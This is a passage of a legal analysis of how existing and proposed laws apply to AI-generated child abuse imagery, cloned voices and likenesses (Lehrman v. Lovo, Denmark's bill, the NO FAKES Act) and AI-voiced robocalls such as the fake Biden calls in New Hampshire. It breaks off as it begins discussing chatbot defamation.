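A third difficulty arises when the picture shows nobody in particular but real abuse images helped train the model that made it. PACT, an American group that campaigns against child trafficking, objects in its response, *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* (2026), that AI images are "not created in a vacuum." Lee made a similar point in his concurrence, citing a finding that a major dataset for training image generators contained hundreds of abuse images. David Thiel of Stanford published that finding in December 2023 about LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of pictures on the web. Developers had used parts of LAION-5B to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

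Lee reasoned that if people want models that can produce such images, they may also want real images to train them on. That demand would be a reason to doubt the Supreme Court's 2002 assumption that artificial images would replace real ones. It would also bring the case closer to *Osborne*, in which the state was trying to destroy a market. The argument is stronger against someone who collects abuse images to train a model than against a company whose software accidentally collected a few hundred among billions of pictures. Lee did not pursue the argument because the government had not raised it and the record contained no evidence about it.

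Anyone who knowingly gathers real abuse images to train a model can be punished under existing law for possessing them, and *Osborne* allows this even when the images are kept at home. It is harder to say how the law applies to the finished model, because federal law has no offense written for it. The statutory definition of a "visual depiction" includes stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image," which Congress wrote with ordinary image files in mind. A prosecutor might argue that a model's numerical parameters fit those words. But a model can be converted into an endless number of pictures, most of them innocent, so a court would have to stretch the definition a long way to treat the model itself as a picture of a child.

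It is also uncertain whether a defendant charged under the 2003 definition could use the defense, which requires him to show that his image was not produced "using any actual minor." If the model learned from photographs of real children, whether or not they showed abuse, a prosecutor could argue that the image was produced using those children. If ordinary photographs count, the defense would be unavailable for nearly every AI image, because any general image generator has learned what children look like from pictures of them. A court that accepted this argument would in effect restore much of the ban that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002.

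### Britain's pseudo-photographs

Britain avoided most of the legal difficulty with images for which no child was photographed by making the offence depend on how the picture looks. The Protection of Children Act 1978 made it a crime to take or distribute an indecent photograph of a child. In 1994, out of concern that people were combining photographs on computers, Parliament added the "pseudo-photograph," an image "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever, which appears to be a photograph." If the main impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the image as showing a child, even if some physical features are an adult's.

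Under that rule, it doesn't matter whether the child exists, whether somebody altered a real photograph or what a model was trained on. The same amendment made it a crime to "make" such an image, and the courts later held that downloading one counts as making it. Possessing one, even at home, is a separate offense. Britain has no equivalent of *Stanley*, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on expression that are necessary to prevent crime or protect the rights of others. In a case like Anderegg's, an English prosecutor could therefore bring a possession charge without proving that the image was obscene or that the child was real.

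The 1994 definition of a pseudo-photograph covers only images that look like photographs. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court held that parts of two photographs visibly taped together did not make a pseudo-photograph. The definition also excludes drawings and cartoons, so Parliament created a separate offence in the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, with a lower maximum sentence, for possessing certain non-photographic pornographic images of children. Photorealistic AI images, however, fell under the 1994 definition as soon as people could make them. This may be the most successful extension in this area of law, and it worked because Parliament defined pseudo-photographs by how they look, however they are made.

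The 1994 rule applies to pictures, so it doesn't cover a model that somebody has adapted to produce them. Britain has since legislated on such models through the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. The bill makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed to create child abuse images, with up to five years in prison. Prosecutors can act on the tool before they find any pictures. The offense doesn't cover general-purpose models that someone could misuse.

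Under the broad British rule, a developer who tested whether a model could produce abuse images risked committing the offense of making one. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorized testers, such as AI companies and child protection charities, run these tests. American developers face a similar risk under section 1466A, which has no exception for testing.

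## Cloned voices and faces, and the move to a right in one's likeness

In April 2023 an anonymous songwriter using the name Ghostwriter released "Heart on My Sleeve," a duet that seemed to feature Drake and The Weeknd, two of the world's most popular singers. Neither was involved. Ghostwriter had written a new song and used AI to make the vocals sound like theirs. Millions of people heard it within two weeks, many of them on TikTok, before the main streaming services took it down.

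Both singers recorded for Universal Music Group, the largest record company, which sent YouTube a DMCA notice. The notice was reportedly based on the producer's tag at the start of the song rather than the voices. The tag is a short spoken phrase that the hip-hop producer Metro Boomin uses as a signature on his tracks, and Universal complained that Ghostwriter had copied it without a license. Without the tag, Universal would have had no obvious copyright claim, even though the song's main attraction was the sound of two of its artists. Spotify and Apple Music also dropped the song, but streaming services don't need a legal reason to do that, and both depend on Universal for a large part of their catalogs.

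The tag was an accident. An imitator who had read about the case would simply leave it out.

### Why copyright allows a sound-alike

American law treats a recorded song as two works, the composition (the melody and lyrics) and the sound recording (a particular performance of them). Only Ghostwriter had a claim to the composition of "Heart on My Sleeve," because it was new. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act limits the rights in a sound recording to copies that recapture "the actual sounds fixed in the recording." Anyone may make an independent recording of other sounds, even if those sounds imitate the original.

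Congress first gave recordings federal copyright in 1971, mainly to stop people from selling pirated tapes, and it deliberately did not prohibit imitation. A tribute band or a maker of cheap cover albums had to pay the songwriter but owed nothing to the owner of the original recording. This did little harm to famous singers as long as a good imitation required a gifted mimic, who had to learn and perform every song. One person with a voice model can produce new recordings in a famous voice all day.

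Universal could also have argued that training the voice models infringed copyright. Whoever built the models presumably copied many of the singers' recordings, and that copying may infringe even if the models' output doesn't. But the claim would be against the person who trained the model, who may be anonymous, and it probably wouldn't justify removing a finished song that contains none of the copied sounds.

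### *Midler v. Ford*

State law sometimes gives a singer a better claim. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. Midler had no copyright claim, because the agency had a license for the song and the commercial didn't use her recording.

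In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit let Bette Midler sue over a commercial that imitated her voice. California's statute on the commercial use of a person's voice didn't help her, because the commercial used another singer's voice. But the court held that a company commits a civil wrong under California's judge-made law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It saw no conflict with copyright law, which protects works fixed in a recording or on paper. A voice is not fixed, so California was protecting Midler's identity rather than a work. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

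The *Midler* rule does not require copying a recording, so it applies to a cloned voice as easily as to a backup singer's imitation. But it protects only famous voices, which excludes nearly everyone, and only when the imitator uses the voice to sell something. Ghostwriter deliberately imitated two very famous voices in "Heart on My Sleeve," but the song advertised no other product. To apply the rule, a court would have had to treat the song itself as the product and then answer the objection that a song is protected speech.

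### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are New York voice-over actors who are well known to the people who hire them, though few listeners would recognize them. According to their complaint, an anonymous buyer on Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace, paid Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 for recordings, promising to use them only for internal, academic research. Another buyer had paid Sage $400 in 2019 for what he called test scripts for radio ads. Both buyers worked for Lovo, a company that sells text-to-speech software, and Sage's buyer was allegedly one of its founders.

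In July 2023 the two actors listened to an episode of the podcast *Deadline Strike Talk* and heard a narrator who sounded exactly like Lehrman. The voice was "Kyle Snow," which Lovo's subscribers could use to read any script. It was allegedly the software's default voice, so people may have used it in thousands of projects. Sage found that Lovo was selling a clone of her voice as "Sally Coleman." When the actors' lawyers objected, Lovo replied that it had full permission and that the two voices had sold poorly.

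The actors sued under almost every law that might apply. In July 2025, in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, a federal judge in Manhattan decided which claims could go forward (Oetken, 2025). At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so nobody has yet proved them.

Sage kept one copyright claim. Lovo had played part of her actual recording to investors alongside the clone to show how close the match was, and had posted the presentation on YouTube. Fiverr's terms require buyers to pay extra to use a voice recording for promotion, and Lovo conceded that it had not paid. Like Universal's complaint about the producer's tag, this claim concerns a few seconds of real recording rather than the voice itself.

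The copyright claims over the clones' own speech failed under section 114(b). Lehrman and Sage alleged that the software made new recordings with the same pitch, timbre, cadence and breathiness as their voices, not that it reproduced their existing recordings. Oetken concluded that they were in effect asking for copyright in their voices, which are too abstract for copyright to cover. He didn't have to decide whether the result might be different for a clone that happened to reproduce a whole recording, with the same words and sounds. The claim that Lovo had helped its subscribers to infringe also failed, because the subscribers had not infringed.

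The actors also complained that Lovo had trained its software on their recordings. Oetken dismissed this claim because their complaint did not explain what training is or how it works, but he allowed them to try again and said the defect might be easy to fix. He also left Lovo free to argue that training was fair use, as another federal judge had found two weeks earlier in a case about the AI company Anthropic's use of books.

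The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, forbids uses of a "name, symbol, or device" that confuse buyers about who made or endorsed something, and celebrities have used it against advertisements with look-alikes. Oetken accepted that a voice could count as a device and that its owner need not be famous, but he rejected Lehrman's and Sage's trademark claims. A trademark has to tell buyers where a product comes from, and their clients were paying for the voices themselves. He relied on a 1990 ruling about a baseball calendar with pictures of Babe Ruth. Ruth was recognizable, but the pictures indicated what was in the calendar, not who had published it.

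Oetken also worried that, under the actors' theory, an actor born with a voice like Sage's might have to defend a lawsuit just for working in the same trade, because a trademark claim requires no bad intent.

Their false advertising claim failed because Lovo had openly sold the voices as clones. Lovo had also promised subscribers "full commercial rights" in whatever they made, which may have been untrue, but the Lanham Act covers misstatements about a product's nature or quality, not its licensing. New York's consumer protection statutes have no such limit, and a claim based on the same promise survived under them. The contract claims also survived. Oetken held that messages exchanged on Fiverr could form a binding contract even though Lovo's people had hidden their identities behind screen names.

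The most important surviving claim was under sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. In 1902 the state's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without asking her. The public was outraged, and the next year the legislature passed the statute specifically to stop such uses. It made it unlawful to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The legislature later added voice.

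Lovo argued that the statute did not cover digital clones of living people. New York had passed a provision about digital replicas of the dead in 2021, and Lovo reasoned that the legislature must have meant to leave the living out. Oetken thought the legislature had no need to mention living people. In a case the actress Lindsay Lohan brought over a video game character, the state's highest court had ruled in 2018 that a computer-generated image can be a "portrait." (Lohan lost because the character was not recognizably her.) Oetken saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. He wrote that a clone might even be worse than an ordinary misuse because it is "capable of saying anything, forever."

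That feature also helped the actors with the deadline for suing, which is one year from first publication. Lovo had first published the clones well over a year before the actors sued. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Oetken held that this might happen whenever the software produced a new clip in the actors' voices.

Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the opinion a "useful map." ("ROP" is the right of publicity, the usual American term for a person's control over commercial use of their identity.) Copyright requires copied sounds and trademark law requires a sign of origin, and a cloned voice may involve neither. New York's statute requires only that somebody used a recognizable voice for trade without written consent, so Oetken had to extend it only slightly to apply it to software.

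But this was one trial judge's ruling on one state's law. The New York statute doesn't apply to news or matters of public interest, or to somebody who clones a neighbor's voice as a cruel joke and earns nothing from it. The contract claim works only against a person who made a promise, so it fails against a stranger who copies a voice from a podcast. Using a cloned voice in phone calls raises a separate question under the federal robocall statute.

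### Denmark's amendment

Denmark's government wants to protect everyone's face and voice by amending the Copyright Act. The parties in parliament reached a broad agreement on the plan in June 2025, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The government first wanted the law to take effect at the end of March 2026 but missed that date. Culture minister Zenia Stampe reintroduced the bill on October 8, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2027.

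Under the proposed sections 73a and 86a, nobody could share a realistic digital imitation of another person's appearance or voice without that person's consent. Performing artists would get the same control over imitations of their performances. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. It would apply whether or not the imitation was sexual or made money, and whether or not the person was famous. These provisions would not prohibit making or keeping an imitation.

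Stampe told Ritzau, the Danish news agency, that somebody had turned a picture from her own profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she had taken the picture herself, so she could probably have complained as its copyright owner. Her other example was Karsten Hønge, a left-wing politician whose likeness people had used in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. Politicians rarely own the news photographs and footage used to make such fakes, but the new right would protect them regardless of who owns the material.

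The bill allows satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that poses a serious danger to others. Stampe admitted that this line would be difficult to draw and said the courts would have to draw it. In practice, platform moderators will first have to decide whether, for example, a fake speech by a minister is satire and, if so, whether it is also dangerous misinformation.

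The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, keeps the older EU rule on hosts that knowingly leave illegal content up and also requires them to let people report such content. The Act treats content as illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of any member state, so once Denmark forbids an imitation, the person imitated can report it through the same channel as any other illegal post. Very large platforms that systematically neglect their duties risk fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

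It is unclear whether the Danish parliament has held its final vote. *Denmark's unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026), by a lawyer at the firm Zacco, referred to a "new deepfake regime" on December 7, but a sponsored article is weak evidence that the bill has passed. Olson's title describes the measure as a "copyright-based tool," while World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) puts it among personality rights. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the bill puts the new right in the Copyright Act but doesn't require the person who holds it to have created anything.

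### The NO FAKES Act

The United States has no federal right of publicity, and state laws on it vary widely. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended a new federal law in a July 2024 report on digital replicas, its term for realistic digital imitations of a person's voice or appearance. The report found existing laws inadequate, narrow and inconsistent, according to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*. Many states protect only people whose identity has commercial value, or forbid only commercial uses. Trademark and copyright law do not make up for these limits.

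The Office wanted Congress to protect everyone, famous or not, and to make people liable for distributing a replica but not for creating one. It wanted the law to let people license their likeness for limited periods but never sell it outright. It declined to recommend protection for an artist's style.

The move to a right in one's likeness centers on the NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe). Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2026, the fourth version in about three years according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, has said that it is for everyone, whether "Tom Hanks or an 8th grader in Wilmington," according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a press release from the office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican.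 The terms described here come from the substitute text that Coons and Blackburn proposed, the US Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

| | Danish bill | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Sharing a realistic digital imitation of someone without consent | Making a highly realistic, computer-generated replica public without authorization, or offering a tool designed to replicate a specific person |
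| Protection after death | 50 years | 10 years, then renewable five years at a time, up to 70 years, if the voice or likeness is still in authorized public use |
| Main exceptions | Satire, parody, and political or social criticism, unless it is seriously dangerous misinformation | News, commentary, scholarship, satire, parody and most documentary uses, but never for sexually explicit replicas |
| How a person gets a replica removed | A report of illegal content under the Digital Services Act | A notice to the platform's registered agent, much like a DMCA notice |

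The American bill would have solved Universal's problem with "Heart on My Sleeve." A company with a singer under an exclusive recording contract could send the notice and sue in its own name, over the voice itself. Ghostwriter could not have defended the song by labeling it as AI-generated, because the bill rules out disclaimers as a defense. An individual who distributed a replica would owe at least $5,000 for each work, or the actual damages and profits if higher. A platform that made no real effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 for a single work.

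It is less clear that the bill would help Lehrman and Sage. It exempts general-purpose cloning software and bans a tool only if the tool is primarily designed or marketed to replicate a "specifically identified" person without permission, or has little other commercial use. Lovo sold Lehrman's voice under an invented name and would no doubt argue that it had identified nobody. The actors could still sue over particular recordings in their voices, such as Lovo's own tutorials, if a court found the voices "readily identifiable," which is harder for a voice actor to show than for Drake. The bill also has no rule about training AI models.

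The bill covers only computer-generated replicas, so it would not apply to an advertiser that hired a human mimic. Midler could still sue, but only under California law. The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, except those that existed on January 2, 2025. New York's statute and Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects a voice against simulation, would therefore remain in force. Much of the inconsistency that the Copyright Office complained about would persist, although the Office wanted a national minimum rather than a uniform rule.

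The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026 (Donaldson, Holland & Knight, 2026). On September 30, Blackburn tried to move it on the Senate floor, but Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked it alone, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next.

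### Selling a face

Copyright is property that authors routinely sell. Critics, including a writer on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog, worry that a likeness right modeled on copyright would let people sell or license away control of their own faces. Oetken cited examples from trademark law as a warning. The explorer Jacques Cousteau assigned his intellectual property to the Cousteau Society before he died, and the society later went to court and stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. In another case, a judge ordered a social media influencer to hand over control of her accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name, though an appeals court partly reversed that order.

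Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has pressed this objection hardest in the United States. Oetken quotes her 2022 *Harvard Law Review* article, in which she argues that marks made from a person's identity involve "autonomy and dignity interests" that ordinary trademarks do not. She has also urged Congress not to let anyone own another person's voice or likeness.

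The NO FAKES Act partly addresses her concerns. While a person is alive, nobody else can own the right, not even through bankruptcy or a court order. A license can last at most ten years, and it must be in writing, signed, and reasonably specific about the intended uses. If the person is under 18, a court must approve the license, which can last at most five years and ends when the person turns 18.

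A performer could still agree to bad terms. A license may be exclusive, so a new singer who needs a record deal could give a label sole control of her digital voice for ten years, which may be most of her career. The limits on duration and wording do not apply where a union contract covers digital replicas. A replica made under a license can also stay in use after the license ends, on the license's terms. That makes sense for films, since a studio can't withdraw a film every ten years. This rule seems to cover only finished recordings and images, so a company could not keep generating new speech from the same model, but the drafters could have been clearer.

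If Lovo had told Lehrman the truth in 2020 and he had accepted $1,200 for a ten-year license to sell his voice in text-to-speech software, the NO FAKES Act would have given him little basis for a claim. The bill protects people from being copied without permission, and a freelancer who needs the work may well give it. New York's written-consent rule has the same weakness. Rothman's position would protect Lehrman from losing the rights to his voice outright, but a law that also protected him from a low price would have to regulate the contract itself.

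The difference between property and personality matters less after death. German courts, which protect a general right of personality, let heirs control the commercial use of a dead person's image, but only for ten years. Denmark proposes 50 years, the period it has traditionally given performers, and the NO FAKES Act could allow 70. The American bill's renewal rule rewards heirs who keep the dead person's voice or face on the market, which suggests that such a long period serves commercial interests rather than a family's grief.

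### Making a platform comply

The main argument for treating a likeness as intellectual property is that it gives platforms a legal reason to act. This argument is strong in the United States because Section 230, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, has an exception for intellectual property. The exception clearly covers federal copyright, but the courts disagree about state rights of publicity. The Ninth Circuit held in 2007 that it covers only federal intellectual property. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighboring states, disagreed in 2021 and let a Philadelphia newsreader sue Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. A singer with a valid *Midler* claim might therefore lose to YouTube in California but win in Pennsylvania.

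The NO FAKES Act classifies itself as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230, which doesn't shield platforms from intellectual property claims. Congress could do without the label by writing a personality right that nobody can license for ten years and adding an exception to Section 230 for it, as it did for sex trafficking claims in 2018. Calling the right property is politically easier, partly because record companies and film studios support a right that they can license.

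In Europe the argument is much weaker. The Digital Services Act covers illegal content of every kind, so Denmark could have put the same ban in a privacy statute and had the same power over platforms. Copyright may still help because platforms are used to handling copyright complaints. In the audit of X, only the copyright complaints worked. If Danes' reports reach the staff and software that process copyright complaints, they may get faster answers. But a platform might instead sort them with the slower complaints about harassment, and nobody can test this until the law is in force.

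Quick removal is dangerous for speech, and the NO FAKES Act has stricter rules than the DMCA both for people who send false notices and for people who want a video restored. Someone who knowingly sends a false notice would owe at least $25,000, whereas under the DMCA the injured person has to prove actual losses. Failing to consider in good faith whether the replica is satire or news would count as knowing. A person who wants a video restored would have to sign a counter-notice in front of a notary, which an anonymous satirist is unlikely to do, and the platform could still choose not to restore it.

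Platforms for user uploads would also have to remove later copies that match a reported replica's digital fingerprint, a code computed from the file. As under the Take It Down Act, a victim would not have to report every repost. But a fingerprint doesn't show why someone posted the file. Although the bill protects a news program that broadcasts a fake speech to expose it, a platform may automatically remove the original file if a journalist uploads it with a warning underneath. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have objected to the bill largely because of this filtering.

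It is unclear whether the First Amendment allows these likeness rights. Courts have accepted rights of publicity mainly against advertising and merchandise, and have been far more protective of films, songs and games that portray real people. The NO FAKES Act covers expressive works directly and relies on a list of exceptions to keep it constitutional. The Copyright Office had preferred a flexible balancing test, because nobody can list in advance every legitimate use of a person's likeness. A fixed list is easier for moderators to apply, but a judge may find that it omits a protected use. "Heart on My Sleeve" would make a good test case, since it was a new song in cloned voices and not news, parody or commentary.

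## A 1991 robocall law applied to AI voices

While a likeness right protects the person whose voice is imitated, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 protects the person who answers the phone. This US law restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice." Congress passed it because people were tired of automated advertising calls to their homes. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service and broadcasting, ruled that the Act also covers AI-generated voices, less than three months after opening an inquiry into the question.

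### Who can sue over a robocall

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment* bans calling a mobile phone with an artificial or prerecorded voice without the "prior express consent" of the person called, except in an emergency. A similar ban covers home landlines, but Congress let the FCC exempt some of those calls, including noncommercial ones.

Liability under the Act depends on the kind of voice used and the lack of consent. Nobody has to prove that the message was false, that the voice resembled anyone in particular, or that the call did any harm. The right to sue belongs to the person who was called, not the person whose voice the caller cloned.

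Someone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500, or for her actual loss if that is greater. A judge can triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. State attorneys general can sue for the same amounts on behalf of their residents, and the FCC can impose fines. Few people would sue over $500, but each call counts separately, so a campaign of 10,000 calls could cost the caller $5 million, or $15 million if a judge tripled the award.

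### The FCC's ruling

Congress never defined "artificial" or "prerecorded." The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) stays close to the ordinary meaning of the words. Under its reasoning, a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking, and a call in which an AI system plays recorded clips uses a prerecorded voice. The FCC also cited *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit had described an artificial voice as including one "originated by artificial intelligence." That case was about text messages, so its outcome did not depend on this description.

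Cloning a voice usually avoids copyright and wiretap law, but replacing a human speaker with software brings a call under the Act.

The FCC also refused to make an exception for technology said to offer "the equivalent of a live agent," such as AI systems that hold a conversation. It relied on its 2020 ruling about soundboards, programs that let a call-center worker talk to a customer by choosing recorded clips. The FCC had ruled that these calls fell under the Act even though a worker chose the clips.

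AI-voiced calls remain legal after the ruling, although some headlines suggested otherwise. As the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), they face the same restrictions as other robocalls. A company may call a customer with an AI voice if she has consented, but it must identify itself at the start of the call. If it is selling something, it needs her consent in writing and must give her a way to stop further calls.

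Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed the FCC's conclusion, and 26 state attorneys general had asked for it. The commissioners approved the ruling unanimously, and it took effect the day they released it. Few extensions of an old law meet so little resistance, and the New Hampshire calls less than three weeks earlier probably helped.

### The fake Biden calls

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a call in a voice that sounded like President Biden's. The voice called Republican efforts in the primary "a bunch of malarkey," a favorite word of his, and told people to save their vote for November. Voting in the primary does not affect a person's right to vote in November.

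Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had written the script. An acquaintance, whom Kramer described as a street magician, made the recording for $150 with software from ElevenLabs. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer then hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of its affiliate, Life Corporation, to place 9,581 calls in about an hour.

The caller ID showed a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. She was involved in a campaign to get Democrats to write in Biden, whose name was not on the primary ballot. The recording also told people to phone her number if they wanted no more calls, so strangers kept ringing her while she was out at dinner. Kramer later said he had done it to bring about regulation, and compared himself to someone who gets through airport security to expose its flaws.

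| Proceeding | Law | What the accuser had to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 | He knowingly caused a false caller ID to appear, and meant to defraud or cause harm | $6 million fine, September 2024 |
| FCC against Lingo Telecom, a phone carrier | FCC rules on verifying caller ID | It vouched for the number without checking the caller's right to use it | $1 million settlement, August 2024 |
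| New Hampshire against Kramer | State criminal law | He tried to deter people from voting by deception, and he impersonated a candidate | Acquittal on all charges, June 2025 |
| Three voters and the League of Women Voters against Kramer | Voting Rights Act, Telephone Consumer Protection Act and two state election laws | He tried to intimidate voters, used an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent, named no sponsor and misrepresented where the call came from | Judgment for $22,500 and a nationwide injunction, November 2025 |

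The FCC did not use the robocall ban against Kramer or Lingo, as Cooley (2024), a law firm, and Inside Global Tech (2024), a legal blog, pointed out. It could have tried, since it had already fined two men $5,134,000 under the 1991 Act for a robocall scheme meant to suppress votes in 2020, as Commissioner Geoffrey Starks noted in his statement on the AI ruling. But the caller-ID law avoided two problems with the robocall ban: Kramer's calls came before the ruling on AI voices, and calls to landlines with no commercial purpose may be exempt.

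Under that law, a caller's intent matters but the content of the call does not, so the FCC treated the cloned voice and the choice of Sullivan's number as evidence that Kramer meant to deceive people. It set the fine at $1,000 a call, doubled it because the conduct was egregious, and applied it to the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the law would not have applied, however convincing the voice. The FCC thought he had probably realized that a call from a fake president would not have had the effect he wanted if it showed Kramer's number.

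The case against Lingo was also about the phone number the calls displayed. American carriers grade the caller ID on calls they originate to tell other carriers how far they can trust it. Lingo gave these calls the highest grade without establishing that the caller had any connection to Sullivan's number. The FCC proposed a $2 million fine, then settled for $1 million and Lingo's promise to check its customers more strictly.

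The state's impersonation charges came closest to punishing the fake voice itself. Kramer admitted that he had organized the calls, but his lawyers argued that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary and that the recording never named him. They also argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary was only a straw poll that the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned. The jury acquitted Kramer of all charges, Ramer (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Juries do not give reasons, so it is unclear which argument worked, but none of them depended on how Kramer had produced the voice.

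### The civil judgment

The three voters who sued Kramer had all recognized that the call was fake, and they all voted. They could still recover under the 1991 Act because it does not require deception. Each was entitled to $500 under the Act and $1,000 under each of the two state election laws. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) tripled the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly, so the robocall law accounted for $1,500 of each award. Kramer's acquittal did not prevent the awards, because the voters sued under different statutes and only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not.

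Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge accepted the voters' factual allegations as true and entered a default judgment. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a contested one would end. For example, the ruling left open whether private people can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that forbids intimidation.

The lawsuit did not really test the FCC's ruling on AI voices either. Kramer's message was an audio file that the equipment played to everyone who answered, so it was plainly a prerecorded voice under the 1991 Act. The same claim would have worked if a person had imitated Biden in the recording.

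Before they settled, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation argued that the calls were exempt because they were political and the three voters had received them on landlines. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025), the judge let the claim under the robocall law survive without deciding whether the exemption applied. Even an exempt call must offer a working way to opt out, and this one sent people to Sullivan's private phone. The FCC's fine had also depended on the use of her number.

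The injunction addresses the harm more directly by forbidding Kramer to use automated dialing for election calls that carry a recording manipulated to make someone appear to say something they never said, unless that person consents. But it binds only Kramer. He told reporters that he would not pay the three voters, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, and the government would have to sue him to collect it.

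### How far courts must follow the FCC

When the FCC issued its ruling on AI voices, most trial judges would have considered themselves bound by it. The Hobbs Act gives federal appeals courts the exclusive power to review the validity of many FCC orders, and many courts took this to mean that a trial judge in an ordinary lawsuit had to accept the FCC's interpretation even if she thought it was wrong.

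The Supreme Court rejected that view, six to three, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* in June 2025. McLaughlin had sued over unsolicited faxes, which the 1991 Act also restricts. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the Act did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts followed that decision. The Supreme Court held that a trial judge must interpret the Act independently, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect."

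McLaughlin benefited from that freedom, but companies that make calls can too. In July 2025, a federal judge in Illinois held that a text message is not a "telephone call" under the Act's do-not-call provisions, although the FCC had long treated texts as calls. One of his reasons was that text messaging was not available in 1991. Other judges have continued to treat texts as calls.

A similar argument about cloned voices would be weaker. "Artificial voice" describes a kind of sound, whatever machine produces it, and computers could already produce crude speech in 1991. A judge who ignored the FCC's ruling would probably still find that a software-generated voice is artificial.

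*McLaughlin* may matter more for the question of who is responsible for a call. The ban on calls to landlines applies to whoever "initiates" the call, and Kramer never dialed a number. A few months before *McLaughlin*, the judge in the New Hampshire case relied on the FCC's view that a person can be liable if he was closely enough involved in placing the call, or if he acted through agents. The October report cited the earlier order to reach the same conclusion about Kramer, who was not there to object. A company that supplies AI voices or calling software and is represented by lawyers would contest the point.

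### Calls in which the AI answers back

As far as published decisions show, no court has seriously tested the FCC's refusal to exempt live AI agents. For landlines, the Act forbids using an artificial voice "to deliver a message," and a company might argue that an agent that listens and replies is holding a conversation instead. The ban on calls to mobile phones does not contain those words, so the argument would not apply there.

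A company could also point out that Congress was worried about machines that could not respond to the people they called. But Congress also wrote in the Act that people find automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message." An agent that can hold thousands of conversations at once could be an even greater nuisance than a recording.

Software that changes a person's voice while she speaks is a harder case. A scammer might use it to sound like someone's grandson, and a call center might use it to soften its workers' accents. The FCC reasoned that cloned voices are artificial because they simulate a human voice and because no person is speaking. Only the first reason applies to a voice changer, since a person is speaking. The scammer has committed fraud regardless, but if the altered voice counts as artificial, the call center might owe $500 for each call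 made without consent.

By September 2024, the FCC had proposed going further than the 1991 Act by requiring callers to disclose at the start of a call that they were using an AI-generated voice. It also wanted to protect people with speech disabilities who use a synthetic voice on the phone, since a ban on artificial voices could otherwise affect them. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule.

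A congressional robocall bill announced in early 2024 would have doubled the penalty for using AI to impersonate somebody with intent to defraud. It did not pass, and Congress does not appear to have amended the 1991 Act since then to address AI voices.

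## False statements and fake images when the service itself is the author

Unlike the robocall law, which applies to an AI voice whatever it says, defamation law depends on the words and on what the person who published them knew or should have known about their truth. It is the clearest example of *authorship-based liability*, which is responsibility for what one writes, says or publishes. When a chatbot falsely tells a user that a stranger is a murderer, nobody at the company wrote the sentence or read it first, so a court has to decide what would count as fault by the company.

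### What a claimant has to prove

American states word the test for defamation differently, but a claimant generally has to prove that the publisher communicated a false and damaging statement of fact about her to someone else, that the publisher was at fault, and that the statement harmed her.

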